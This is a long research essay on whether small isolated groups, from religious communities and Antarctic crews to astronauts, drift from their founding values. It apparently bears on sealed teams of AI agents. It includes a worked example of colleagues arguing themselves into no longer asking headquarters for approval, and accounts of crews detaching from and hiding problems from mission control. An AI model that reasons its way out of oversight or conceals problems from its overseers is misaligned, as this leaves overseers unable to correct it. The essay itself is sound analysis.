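Nunn's model gives less support to the claim that small groups are stable. It assumes an unlimited population, in which chance effects average out. Its traditionalists copy at random, as in the drift models, so a group of ten would drift, and only the investigators would counteract this. For an arbitrary custom, or a value that no experiment could show to be right, the investigators have nothing to discover and so can't correct the drift. People in the model also choose only once, at birth, whereas many kibbutz members changed their minds as adults. In a team that never replaces anybody, values can change only in this way.

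### Whether leaving explains the stability

The main objection to the religious cases is that people who disagree with the group leave it, so those who remain look faithful, whatever the group's size or methods.

To see how much this could explain, suppose a share d of each generation rejects the founding values, and everyone who rejects them leaves. The group would look perfectly stable to outsiders. If the dissenters had stayed and raised children who agreed with them, a share (1 − d)^g of the group would still hold the founding values after g generations.

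| Share leaving per generation | Group with roughly that rate | Share still loyal after five generations if nobody had left |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Hutterites into the 1970s | 90% |
| 5% | Geauga Amish born 1958–67 | 77% |
| 15% | Amish today | 44% |
| 30% | Geauga Amish born 1928–37 | 17% |

So leaving could hide a real but slow loss. To hide a halving of support for the founding values over five generations, roughly 125 years, about 13 percent of each generation would have to leave, which is close to the present Amish rate. The old Hutterite rate was too low to hide much. Neither rate could hide a change as fast as the kibbutzim's, where about seven communities in ten gave up equal sharing within about fifteen years. If seven members in ten had turned against equal sharing in that time, seven in ten would have had to leave to hide it. About a fifth of members did leave between 1983 and 1995,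 and because productive members were more likely to go, their departure made equal sharing harder to afford.

The calculation treats every leaver as a dissenter, which favors the objection. *The Nine*, a Hutterite's reply to a book by nine former members, points out that people leave colonies for many reasons and that some come back. But a dissenter who stays can persuade others, so one departure may prevent several changes of mind. In Geauga, at least one younger child left in 60 percent of the families whose eldest had left, compared with 15 percent of other families. Greksa and Korbin think this could reflect either imitation or a shared upbringing. If each Amish leaver would have converted one other person by staying, the hidden loss would be 30 percent per generation, and leaving could account for most of the apparent stability.

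A comparison between Amish groups counts against the objection. If people leaving produced the stability, the strictest groups ought to lose the most people. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* summarises research that found the reverse, with fewer than 6 percent leaving the more traditional groups and about half leaving the most progressive ones. The sociologist Donald Kraybill notes that conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Some who stay may therefore comply without agreeing.

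Departures may also change a group gradually. Of the 674 Geauga families with grown children, 22 accounted for 37 percent of the leavers. If the inclination to leave runs in families, each round of departures makes the remaining population more inclined to stay, which would help explain why the rate of leaving fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. The Hutterites were selected much more sharply in Dakota, where two-thirds of the emigrants chose private farms.

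### What a sealed group could copy

Teaching children from the age of three requires births, and so does planned splitting, because a colony that doesn't grow has no reason to divide. The Shakers had no children of their own and too few converts, and only a handful remain. Adult baptism is meaningful only if people can refuse it and live elsewhere, and common property can discourage people from leaving only if they have somewhere to go.

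Some of the mechanisms that preserve a group's values depend on outsiders. Plain dress and a separate dialect set the Amish apart from their neighbours, and Greksa and Korbin suggest that these symbols grew stronger as the surrounding society became more different. Persecution is less clearly helpful, since the Hutterites gave up common property once while persecuted and once in relative peace. Hutterite colonies and Amish congregations can also compare themselves with hundreds of others like them. When only a few Hutterites were left, they needed outsiders to restore common property, their central practice.

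Other mechanisms need only rules that the members keep wanting to enforce. A sealed team of ten could read a founding text aloud at set times, choose its leaders by lot as the Amish do, examine each new tool before adopting it, and follow a fixed procedure for rebuke and forgiveness. But members may stop wanting to enforce such rules, as kibbutz members did when they voted to change their bylaws.

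## The view that group discussion pushes change in one direction

Members of a group usually talk about a rule before they stop enforcing it. Psychologists who study group discussion expect such talk to make the group's average opinion more extreme in the direction it already leaned, an effect they call group polarization. Suppose the firm from earlier sent out a hundred sealed teams that all mildly favoured frank speech. Chance in copying would move the teams in different directions, and strict teaching would keep their views the same, but group polarization would make most of them blunter.

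### From risky decisions to politics

The research began in 1961 with Stoner's master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner gave management students twelve problems, such as whether a man with a secure job for life should join a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which he would recommend the riskier choice. Groups of students then had to agree on a figure, and afterwards each student answered again in private. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reports that 12 of the 13 groups chose more risk than their members had chosen alone. In the final private answers, 39 percent had moved towards risk, 16 percent towards caution, and 45 percent hadn't moved.

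Psychologists called this the "risky shift" until they found decisions on which discussion made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane with severe stomach pain. The direction of the shift depended on which way members leaned at the start, and groups that leaned more strongly shifted further.

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. French students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, discussed them, and agreed on a rating. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude report in *Group-Induced Extremization* that the average rose from 0.90 to 1.18 for de Gaulle and fell from −0.61 to −1.09 for Americans. The students kept the new positions when they later answered in private. The shifts are modest across the experiments that Lamm and colleagues tabulate, ranging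 from about 2 to 13 percent of the scale's width.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested ordinary citizens. They recruited 63 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and put them in groups of about six with others from the same city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Boulder's groups became more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Ten or so groups are not many, but all six comparisons went the predicted way, which would happen only once in 64 times if each were a coin toss. (They aren't quite independent, since the same people discussed all three issues.)

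A group's average can become more extreme even if no member does. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, for an average of +1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes, the average rises to +2, although the members are now closer to neutral on average. They thought that dissenters moving toward the majority explained much of the published evidence, but not all of it, since one experiment found that individual positions also became more extreme.

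### How an argument pool can move five people

There are two main explanations for why the majority might move as well. One is that a group that leans one way knows more arguments for that side. Suppose five colleagues are discussing whether to stop asking headquarters for approval before they act. Between them they know six arguments for stopping (1 to 6) and two against (a and b). Each person's view is the number of arguments they know for stopping minus the number they know against.

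| Member | Knows in favour | Knows against | View before | View after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3 | a | +2 | +4 |
| Ben | 1, 4 | a | +1 | +4 |
| Chloe | 2, 5 | a | +1 | +4 |
| Dan | 3, 6 | b | +1 | +4 |
| Eva | 1 | a, b | −1 | +4 |

The average starts at +0.8. Once everyone has heard every argument, all five are at +4, well above where even Ana began. The group moved because, on average, fewer than two people knew each argument in favour, while three already knew each objection. Nobody gave in to pressure or invented anything. If all five had known the same arguments beforehand, talking would have changed nothing, which may be why people shift least on issues they have already thought about a lot. If a visitor from headquarters brought three objections that the five had never heard, everyone would fall back to +1, close to the group's starting average.

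The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. They like to think that they have a little more than their colleagues of whatever the group admires, such as courage or candour. When they learn that the others are just as candid, they take a more extreme position to stay ahead. Sunstein reports that people who saw each other's answers without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. This suggests that comparison plays a part, but people may also treat the opinions of others as evidence about what is right.

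Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis combined 33 results from 21 articles. He concluded that both mechanisms contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect. People also shift more when they like the other members, see them as similar to themselves and feel they share a common fate. An isolated team would probably meet all these conditions.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed a more dramatic account in 1972. He studied American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the 1961 invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy's advisers approved, and argued that close-knit groups can come to value agreement more than sound judgement. He called this groupthink. In his theory, the main condition for groupthink was cohesion. The others were isolation from outside advice, similar backgrounds, a leader who makes his preference known, no set procedure for weighing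 alternatives, and stress with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think they can't fail, assume they are morally right, explain away warnings and hold crude views of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents, and some of them shield the leader from unwelcome information.

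This could sometimes describe an isolated team, but the full theory has done poorly in tests. James Esser reviewed 25 years of research in 1998 and found that cohesion generally did not have the effect Janis predicted. He found better support for some of the other conditions, particularly a leader who pushes a preferred option. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reached a similar verdict on the full model that year. Janis had also started from decisions already known to have gone wrong, which makes it easy to find faults in how people reached them. For a small team, a leader who speaks first is probably a bigger risk than members' fondness for each other.

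### When discussion has a moderating effect

The groups in the early experiments heard only their own members' arguments. In Deliberative Polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of people also read balanced briefing materials and question a panel of experts, as well as talking in small moderated groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 of these polls, with 2,601 combinations of group and issue, and measured whether each group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale. It found no routine polarization and, if anything, a faint tendency towards the middle. Some opinions moved a long way against the initial lean. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 percent in one set of Fishkin's discussions.

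These samples include people who disagree, so we can't tell from the polls whether the balanced materials or the mixed groups prevented polarization. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, separated the two by comparing mixed groups with groups whose members all held similar views on immigration. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) report in *Deliberation in Group Decisions* that, in that research, deliberation reduced polarization even among like-minded people.

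Jachimowicz and Puppe then ran their own test without a moderator or briefing materials. They gave 216 people ten points each, with each point worth half a euro, to keep or donate to a local refugee organization. Each person decided alone, then discussed the question in a group of three by anonymous chat for up to 15 minutes and voted, then decided alone again. In groups made up entirely of selfish people, members first kept 9.04 points on average. After discussion they voted to keep 7.19, whereas polarization would have led them to keep more. When they decided alone again, they kept 8.58.

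This is good evidence against a universal law, but people who keep nine points out of ten have little room to become more extreme. Arguing for greed in front of others is also hard. Sunstein describes a similar imbalance among mock jurors, whose discussions raised damages against companies whether the jurors had started high or low, because a larger award was easier to argue for. The direction of a shift may therefore depend on both where the members lean and which arguments sound respectable. A newly isolated team would bring its sense of what sounds respectable from the parent population, and this might restrain the team for a while.

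Sunstein also notes that people with extreme views tend to hold them more confidently, which helps them persuade others. But when Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked small groups to agree on how acceptable controversial actions were, confident people with moderate views helped the groups reach consensus. One such person could make a large difference in a group of ten.

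*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review of eighty papers, about half of which reported that discussion increased polarization and half that it reduced it. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since many researchers use "polarization" to mean a wider spread of opinions, not a shift in the average. Goyal and colleagues measured spread in online discussions across 32 countries and found that it grew on some issues and shrank on others. Participants' positions relative to one another also changed, so that the most sceptical person before a discussion was less likely to be the most sceptical afterwards. This suggests that the members of a group don't all shift outwards together.

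An isolated team is more like the groups in the early experiments than those in a Deliberative Poll, because no outsider moderates its discussions or supplies arguments its members haven't thought of. It could bring a library of opposing arguments, but that would help only if members chose to read them.

### Whether the shift continues

How fast a group diverges depends on whether a second meeting moves it as far as the first did. The French students' opinion of de Gaulle moved 0.28 points. If they had met weekly and moved that far every time, they would have reached the end of the scale in eight weeks. Committees meet weekly for years without reaching the extremes on everything they discuss, so the shift must usually slow down or reverse. But committee members also talk to people outside the committee, so they are only weak evidence about a sealed group.

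In 1999, Sunstein expected repeated discussions to push members beyond the most extreme position any of them had held at the start, but he found no study that had tested this. He suspected that polarization usually stops when something from outside interrupts it, such as a new member or new information. Sunstein (2009) adds that separation lets a group discredit outside views, which leaves nothing to interrupt the polarization.

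The explanations for polarization make different predictions here. If members move because they hear new arguments, they should stop when they have heard them all. Suppose that at each meeting the five colleagues hear half of the arguments they still lack. Their average view after k meetings is then

4 − 3.2 × 0.5^k

which gives +2.4 after one meeting, +3.2 after two and +3.9 after five. After that they barely move until somebody thinks of a new argument. If most of the shift comes from a minority giving way, it ends when the minority has joined the majority. Comparison is less reassuring, because everybody can't be ahead of the average, and members who keep trying will keep pushing it outwards until the position becomes too costly or too silly to hold.

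People may also move by repeating themselves. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members stated their own views and how often they heard the views of others, and found that repeated expression made attitudes more extreme. Goyal and colleagues found a compatible pattern in 6,232 statements from student discussions in the United States. Groups moved further towards a position when its supporters gave reasons for it, but new content in the statements made no comparable difference. This finding is a correlation, but it counts against the prediction that a group stops moving when it runs out of new arguments.

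Researchers have little evidence from groups followed over time. Jachimowicz and Puppe saw the effect of discussion disappear within a half-hour session, whereas the French students kept their new positions at least as long as Moscovici and Zavalloni tested them. Participants in the 32-country discussions attended up to four sessions but completed surveys only before the first and after the last, so the effect of each session is unknown. Researchers have also tested for converging values in a simulated Mars crew, whose members had months to influence each other.

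The best long-term case is probably Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington, a small and rather secluded women's college in Vermont, in the 1930s. Most students came from conservative families and grew more liberal over their years there, and most were still liberal decades later. So a close community can change political attitudes gradually and for good. But these students moved away from their initial leaning and towards that of their teachers, which fits pressure from an established local norm better than it fits group polarization. (Leaders who keep raising their demands can also keep a group moving after its own arguments have run out.)

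A group seems most likely to shift a lot on a single issue in the first few discussions and much less later, though no study has followed an isolated group closely enough to confirm this. A team's total divergence could still grow if it kept meeting new issues. Each would bring arguments that only some members knew, and a team that had shifted on earlier issues might approach the next with a stronger leaning.

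## Do adults change during an Antarctic winter, and does it last?

Antarctic winter crews are among the few isolated groups that researchers have followed from month to month. At most stations a few dozen adults, and sometimes only a dozen, live together for most of a year. Nobody can join or leave during that time, and many of the crew fill in questionnaires during their stay. If adults' values change quickly in small isolated groups, the change should be visible in these crews, but most of the questionnaires measure mood rather than values.

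### Nine months without a plane

Concordia, a French and Italian station on the high Antarctic plateau, has a winter crew of 12 to 15. Nobody can reach it from mid-February to mid-November. The nearest station is 560 kilometres away, the average winter temperature is −51°C, and the sun stays below the horizon from early May to about 10 August. Other crews are larger. Around the year 2000, about 50 people wintered at the American station at the South Pole and about 200 at McMurdo, on the coast.

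These crews are physically cut off, but they can still hear from home. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* notes that communication with the outside world has greatly improved, though the systems sometimes fail. Concordia has a limited internet connection. We therefore can't learn from a modern winter what happens to a group that hears nothing from its parent population. A winter is also short for a fast team, which at a speed-up factor of 1,000 would live through nine months in about six and a half hours of ordinary time.

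### Mood, sleep and the third quarter

Frederick Cook, the doctor on the first expedition to winter in Antarctica, described symptoms in 1898–99 that almost every later expedition has reported. *On the Ice*, the anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas's overview of four decades of research, reports that among the winterers he interviewed at McMurdo in 1989, about 64 percent had trouble sleeping, 62 percent felt depressed, 52 percent had difficulty with concentration or memory, and 48 percent were more irritable than usual. Most of these symptoms were mild. About 5 percent of winterers develop a psychiatric disorder, which is no higher than the American average, although psychiatrists screen winterers beforehand. Among 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, 63 percent had more symptoms late in the winter than early on, but 28 percent had fewer.

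Much of the change follows the season and starts to reverse before anyone leaves the station. University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds* describes research over two winters at Concordia, in which sleep worsened and positive emotions declined as the winter went on, then recovered when the sun came back. The winterers also used every coping strategy on the questionnaire less, including problem-solving and denial, and then resumed them. Palinkas links some of the mood changes to the effect of cold on thyroid hormones.

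In 1991, Bechtel and Berning proposed the popular theory that people slump just after the midpoint of a mission of any length, because they realize that they still have as long to go as they have already endured. Palinkas saw support for this "third-quarter phenomenon" at the South Pole, where mood was worse from July to October than from March to June. But mood was about equally bad in the third and fourth quarters, so the slump lasted for the whole second half. In the same overview, he describes winter symptoms that peak at midwinter and decline in the third quarter. The midpoint of an Antarctic winter also falls close to its darkest weeks, so a slump then could come from passing the midpoint or from the lack of light.

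Hawkes and Norris did a meta-analysis of Antarctic mood studies and did not find the predicted third-quarter pattern. The review *Human social isolation and stress* calls the effect controversial and suggests that it may occur only when people know how long their isolation will last. The theory is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a team with no end date would feel, let alone how its values would change.

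### How crews split

Relationships within a crew seem to deteriorate more steadily than mood. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* reports no change over the winter on several standard scales of depression, anxiety, stress and emotion, though tension, anger and fatigue rose on another. But the share of winterers who thought their team was at least moderately cohesive fell from 96 percent in April to 58 percent in September, and the share who saw at least moderate conflict in relationships rose from 30 to 73 percent. Both measures were at their worst in September, after the sun had returned.

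Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed one Concordia crew of twelve. In months 1, 3, 6 and 9, the winterers wore sensors for two weeks that recorded who was close to whom, and then answered questions about those two weeks. Loneliness and conflict rose over the winter, and cohesion fell. Suspicion also rose, but from a very low level. On a scale from 16 to 80, the average score for believing that other people were watching or gossiping about oneself went from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6. (The reported p-value of 0.03 for that rise appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A model fitted to all four surveys also found an increase.)

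The French and Italian crew members mostly spent time with their compatriots, especially in month 9. This suggests that people may copy mainly within a group smaller than the whole crew. A crew of twelve that splits into two language groups might drift more like two groups of six.

The other sensor results are hard to interpret. Recorded contact per person fell between the first and last periods, yet in their discussion Cantisani and colleagues say it increased. They also report that people noticed more conflict in periods when they had more contact, and suggest that close confinement may do more harm than isolation. But the sensors recorded no contact on about 40 percent of the days, partly because people took them off, sometimes when they wanted to be alone. The study also covers only one crew, two of whom left for medical reasons after the first round and were replaced.

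Comparisons between crews are more useful for studying drift. *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, by Johnson, Palinkas and Boster, uses monthly data on who spent time with whom in three South Pole crews. All three lived in the same station, did the same kind of work and were isolated for about nine months. One crew began the winter with a single organizer, whose dinners and parties brought scientists and tradespeople together. By midwinter that person had withdrawn from most social life after being harassed, mainly by one other member. Nobody took over, and the crew split into subgroups, largely dividing scientists from tradespeople. Another crew had three organizers and a comedian who was friendly with both groups and was named as the crew's clown by more than two-thirds of its members. Its scientists and tradespeople stayed in touch, and it held more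 social events than either of the other crews.

Palinkas also compared moods in the South Pole crews. One crew had three cliques of five people, based on whether they spent their evenings in the biomedical area, the library or the bar, and another six people who belonged to none. That crew was more anxious, depressed and angry than one in which 16 of 27 members considered themselves a single core group. But the difference lasted all winter, so unhappiness may have produced the cliques instead of the other way round, and we can't tell which from one crew of each type.

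The same surroundings evidently didn't change every crew in the same way. One person's behaviour could alter the social life of two dozen people, as we would expect if small groups drift. But the cause wasn't random copying, and these studies recorded friendships rather than beliefs.

People in a sealed group may influence each other less than one would think. At the South Pole, crew members asked for and gave less advice as the winter went on. Palinkas reports that winterers at the two American stations spent up to 60 percent of their leisure time alone in their rooms. They avoided relying on each other for emotional support, partly because everyone had the same problems. Nine months of confinement may therefore include far fewer influential conversations than nine months in a friendly office.

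### Station customs and unspoken debts

Each crew develops its own customs, which Palinkas calls a microculture. Some are house rules, such as leaving no dirty dishes in the mess hall or taking off outdoor boots before entering someone else's building. Others are rites of membership. To join the Three Hundred Club at the South Pole, people sit in a sauna at 200°F and then run outside into −100°F wearing only their boots. Crews also enforce some norms severely. A few members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team once broke the rules by leaving for a weekend on Mount Erebus without telling anyone, and bad weather delayed their return. The rest of the station effectively ostracized them, because less qualified people would have had to search for them.

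Pottier (2024), in *Exchanged time in shared isolation*, describes subtler rules at Dumont d'Urville, a French coastal station where she wintered in a crew of 24. She worked as an ornithologist while studying her colleagues as an anthropologist. There was hardly anything to buy, so people gave each other their free time instead of money. In one example, two colleagues helped a third carry solar panels and instruments onto the pack ice, and over the following weeks he helped one of them move equipment and the other wash dishes. People could also help everyone at once. A weather forecaster cleared snow from the footbridges after each blizzard and received favours from all over the station.

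Nobody explained these rules, and people rarely mentioned the debts. But if someone accepted help from the whole crew and returned it only to two friends, the others would gradually stop helping. People with light workloads were under particular pressure to volunteer. One scientist told Pottier that helping the technical staff had kept others from judging him by his short hours. Even near the end of the winter, members disagreed about whether clearing snowdrifts for the summer campaign was a duty or a favour.

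A group of adults can learn a detailed set of norms within months, but it is less clear how far this counts as divergence, because the crews don't invent most of the norms. A quarter of Pottier's crew had been to Antarctica before, and each outgoing crew trains its successors. At the South Pole, according to *Winterover Statistics*, 1,766 people filled 2,207 winter places between 1957 and 2025, so a fifth of the places went to somebody who had already wintered there. Many of the customs also have an obvious purpose in a crowded building surrounded by snow. Someone who follows the boot rule all winter and drops it at home has learned which rules apply where, without changing what they value.

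### What happens to values

Admiral Richard Byrd, who led American expeditions to Antarctica, wrote of "a subtle reorganization of values" among his men. He seems to have meant how they valued each other, since his example was that men who were normally ignored had gained recognition. Later researchers have rarely checked whether winterers' own priorities change. None of the winter studies described so far used a values questionnaire.

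The best data come from astronauts. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, cite only four earlier questionnaire studies of values in simulated missions and polar expeditions. They surveyed twelve male astronauts who each spent 168 to 215 days in orbit. Each man read 21 short descriptions of people with different goals, such as someone who likes to be free to plan and not depend on others, and rated how much each person resembled him. He did this about 60 days before launch, monthly in orbit, and again 7 to 10 days after landing.

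The astronauts' ratings of benevolence (concern for the people one often deals with) and security fell during the mission, then rose again towards the end and after landing. Power (status and control over others) and hedonism (pleasure) rose early and later declined. These scores are relative, because Sandal and Smith adjusted each man's ratings for his own average. A fall in benevolence could therefore mean that he cared less about his crewmates, or only that food and privacy had temporarily become more important to him.

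Sandal and Smith offer two explanations. People may give more weight to whatever they are deprived of, and less to values they can't currently act on. Results from two simulated missions fit these explanations. In one, the crew gave less weight to benevolence while they were losing interest in group activities and wanting more privacy. In the other, the crew gave more weight to hedonism while they were complaining about the food. Both explanations imply that people's old priorities should return when their circumstances do, as largely happened among the astronauts.

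There is also little sign that crew members persuade each other to adopt the same values. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* followed six people for 520 days, with monthly questionnaires about their values and the tension that differences caused. In an earlier and shorter Mars simulation, the crew's values did not converge, and if anything they moved apart. This is evidence against strong pressure to conform, at least among six people who knew that researchers were watching for it, but it doesn't rule out divergence from the parent population.

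The space station is a mild test in other ways. Half the crew changed about every three months during the study, and all of them worked closely with people on the ground. This regular contact may well have kept the astronauts' values from changing more.

### Coming home

If isolation changes people permanently, some of the evidence should appear when they return. *A Longitudinal Study of Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel* (Palinkas, 1986) cites a 1979 dissertation that found adjustment problems and "culture shock" to be common among returning winterers. In memoirs, winterers, polar travellers and astronauts similarly complain that crowds and noise irritate them, that their families have learned to manage without them, and that nobody at home can replace the crew.

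People can have all of these difficulties without their values having changed. Someone who hasn't seen a stranger for nine months will find a supermarket tiring until they get used to it again. The family at home may have changed more than the person who left, by taking over the bills or the discipline of the children. Missing the crew is a kind of grief. Difficulties can also follow a trip too short for values to drift. Buzz Aldrin wrote about his depression and drinking in the years after the eight-day Apollo 11 mission. His trouble seems to have had more to do with fame and the loss of a goal than with isolation.

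Some returned astronauts do report lasting changes in what they care about. *Positive psychological outcomes of spaceflight* reports on a questionnaire sent to 175 people who had flown in space. The 39 who replied all had positive reactions, most strongly to the beauty and fragility of the Earth, and they reported changes in attitudes and behaviour. But more than three-quarters of the people contacted didn't answer, and those with good experiences to report may have been more likely to reply.

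The psychologist Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues tried to compare astronauts' values before, during and after flight by counting references to those values in the autobiographies, interviews and oral histories of 125 astronauts. After their return, the astronauts referred more often to universalism (concern for all people and for nature), spirituality, and power in the sense of social recognition. Sandal and Smith point out that this method relies on autobiography and memory, which may be unreliable. In *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience*, Milanov, Vlaev and colleagues compared an observer's notes from a Bulgarian summer expedition with later interviews, and found that some members played down early tensions that the observer had recorded. Returned astronauts also spend years answering questions about how the Earth looked, so they have many chances to talk about universalism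 and may convince themselves of what they say.

Even if the change is real and permanent, it probably isn't drift, because astronauts from many crews report much the same change. They had all seen the Earth from orbit, and the public expected them to have been moved by it. The increase in references to social recognition may simply reflect their new fame.

### The Navy's comparison group

In *Health and Performance of Antarctic Winter-Over Personnel*, Palinkas (1985) compared 327 enlisted US Navy men who had wintered with 2,396 others who had volunteered and passed the same psychological screening but hadn't gone. Almost nobody else in this field has managed such a comparison. Over a follow-up of up to fifteen years, the winterers had a 21 percent lower rate of first hospitalization than those who stayed behind.

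It would be easy to conclude that an Antarctic winter is good for people, and Palinkas has suggested that it might be. The timing of the difference counts against this. His later study divided the first four years after screening into six-month periods:

| Months since screening | Where the winterers were | Winterers' hospitalization rate as a multiple of the others' |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Mostly still at home | 0.29 |
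| 6–12 | In Antarctica | 0.40 |
| 12–18 | In Antarctica | 0.65 |
| 18–24 | Back for up to six months | 0.86 |
| 24–30 | Back for six to twelve months | 1.43 |
| 30–180 | Back for longer | 0.82 |

The winterers' advantage in hospitalizations was largest before most of them had left, most likely because a man who fell seriously ill between screening and departure would have stayed home and been counted in the comparison group. Palinkas offers another possibility, that men began to adapt as soon as the Navy selected them, but it is hard to see how this could have cut hospitalizations by 71 percent within months. The higher rate in the second half-year after return rests on only 14 hospitalizations and is well within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence that coming home harmed the men's health.

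Hospital records reveal little about values. Service records are slightly more informative, because the Navy has firm norms and punishes people who break them. A man who came back from Antarctica with less respect for authority might miss duty, lose rank or desert. Promotions, demotions and desertions were about as common among winterers as among the others. Unexcused absences were twice as common among winterers, at 2.4 percent against 1.2 percent, but this was only eight men when about four would be expected, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the winter had no large lasting effect on whether these men fitted back into the Navy. They could still have changed in many ways that the Navy didn't record.

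### What screening and the lack of controls hide

The studies of mood and cohesion have no such comparison group. Twelve people who grow lonelier at Concordia are also short of oxygen and daylight, and they have been working with the same colleagues for months. A new team at an ordinary workplace might also begin with high hopes and quarrel more by the ninth month. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow a team of screened volunteers who did similar work together but went home every evening. The decline in cohesion is well established in several crews, but without this comparison researchers can't attribute it to isolation.

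Screening makes it harder to generalize from winter crews to other people. Psychologists reject people with current symptoms or a psychiatric history, and those who remain have volunteered to spend a winter with strangers. In Palinkas's data, the men whose symptoms declined over the winter had less need than others to include people or be included by them. Such people may be harder to influence, and if so, a more sociable team would change more than these crews did. Many volunteers may also be at a turning point in their lives, and might have changed wherever they spent the year. Comparing them with accepted volunteers who stayed at home can correct for this, but it can't show how unscreened people would respond.

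The quick recovery may depend on the prospect of going home. According to the University of Manchester's account of psychological hibernation, people may stop struggling against bad conditions when they know things will improve at a certain point. A winterer who expects to be back with her family in November has good reason to keep the habits and priorities she will need there. A group with no return date would lack that reason, and we can't learn how it would behave from winter crews, who all expect to go home.

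Small samples could also hide slow changes. A simple before-and-after comparison of twelve people can reliably detect an average shift only if it is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. A shift a third of that size would usually go unnoticed in a single winter, but if it continued at the same rate for ten winters, it would grow to more than three times that minimum.

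## Do space crews pull away from mission control?

An Antarctic winter crew mostly runs its own station, so people outside might not notice if its priorities changed. A space crew answers every day to mission control, which plans its work. The crew has to follow instructions and report problems while living somewhere controllers can't go. Of the groups researchers have studied closely, a space crew is probably most like a small team working out of sight on other people's behalf.

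### Anger and silence

Crew members who are annoyed with each other may take it out on controllers, because they have to get along with the people they live with. Psychiatrists call this displacement. *Psychology in deep space* (Kanas, 2015) describes two studies of 30 astronauts and cosmonauts and 186 controllers during missions of four to seven months. The crews' mood and relationships didn't change significantly over time, but crew members felt mission control gave them too little support, which Kanas interprets as displaced tension.

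Crew detachment is an isolated crew's growing tendency to tell mission control less and rely on its own judgement. The Russian researcher Vadim Gushin found that space crews talked to the ground about fewer things and filtered what they said, which he called "psychological closing". The crews also came to see some outsiders as opponents. Shved, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *General tendencies in external communication of the autonomous crews*, write that a detached crew may avoid mission control's advice and decide by its "own values and priorities", which would be the most serious kind of divergence. But they measured only how often the crew sent messages, what the messages were about, and how the crew's faces and voices changed.

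Displacement is hard to prove, because the controllers may really be at fault. In *The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023) counted types of statement in 15 cosmonauts' daily conversations with the ground. Complaints were 3.5 times as common on days with a heavy workload as on ordinary days, and confrontational statements were 4.5 times as common. The researchers interpreted this as displacement. But mission control sets the schedule, so the cosmonauts may have been complaining about overwork to the people responsible for it.

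### The Skylab "mutiny"

The most famous story of a crew turning against mission control is false. In it, the three astronauts of Skylab 4, the last mission to the first American space station, turned off their radio in late December 1973 and took a day off in protest. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 "Strike" in Space* traces the story to a 1976 article in The New Yorker and a 1980 Harvard Business School teaching case, which dated the strike to 27 December. Mission transcripts show that the crew did medical tests, observed the Sun for seven and a half hours and made three television broadcasts that day.

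The crew probably did miss some calls, but the accounts differ on why. Ed Gibson, in an interview for the BBC's *Skylab*, recalled that the three had begun taking turns to listen to the morning briefing, and one day they got confused and nobody listened for a whole orbit, about 90 minutes. The commander, Gerald Carr, remembered a day off when they forgot to set up the radios (quoted in collectSPACE, 2020). NASA suggests instead that people misunderstood either an orbit on 25 December when the station was out of range or a technical fault three days later. Both astronauts recalled a fuss in the press, but NASA found no mention of a strike in newspapers or trade journals from that month. The transcripts are better evidence than memories from decades later, and in every version the silence was short and unintended.

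Much earlier in the mission, the crew did deliberately hide something from mission control. American Spacecraft's *The Last Mission*, a chapter of NASA's official Skylab history, describes how William Pogue vomited a few hours after launch. Carr and Gibson expected the doctors to overreact, so they reported only that he was nauseated, and discussed throwing the bag of vomit down the trash airlock. They had forgotten a tape recorder was running. The next day the chief of the astronaut office reprimanded them on an open channel.

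After that the crew carefully recorded their mistakes, but they didn't like to discuss their problems where reporters could hear. They could talk to a tape recorder instead, but controllers had to wait nearly a day for the transcripts. The planners had also given the crew far too much work, and for weeks did little about their requests for less. On 30 December the two sides discussed the problems by radio and agreed to protect days off and leave more time between tasks. The disputes over the schedule stopped, and the crew finished with more science than NASA had planned.

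This crew concealed something within hours of leaving Earth, which is too soon for isolation to have changed what they cared about. They also worked better with the ground once they had more say. Gibson's later complaints were also mostly about methods. Both sides wanted good data, but in the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project's *Edward G. Gibson* (2000), he said that controllers wouldn't let the crew decide not to take data when clouds covered three-quarters of the view. He also regretted that the crew had not trained together with mission control, which had already run two Skylab missions and saw less need for it.

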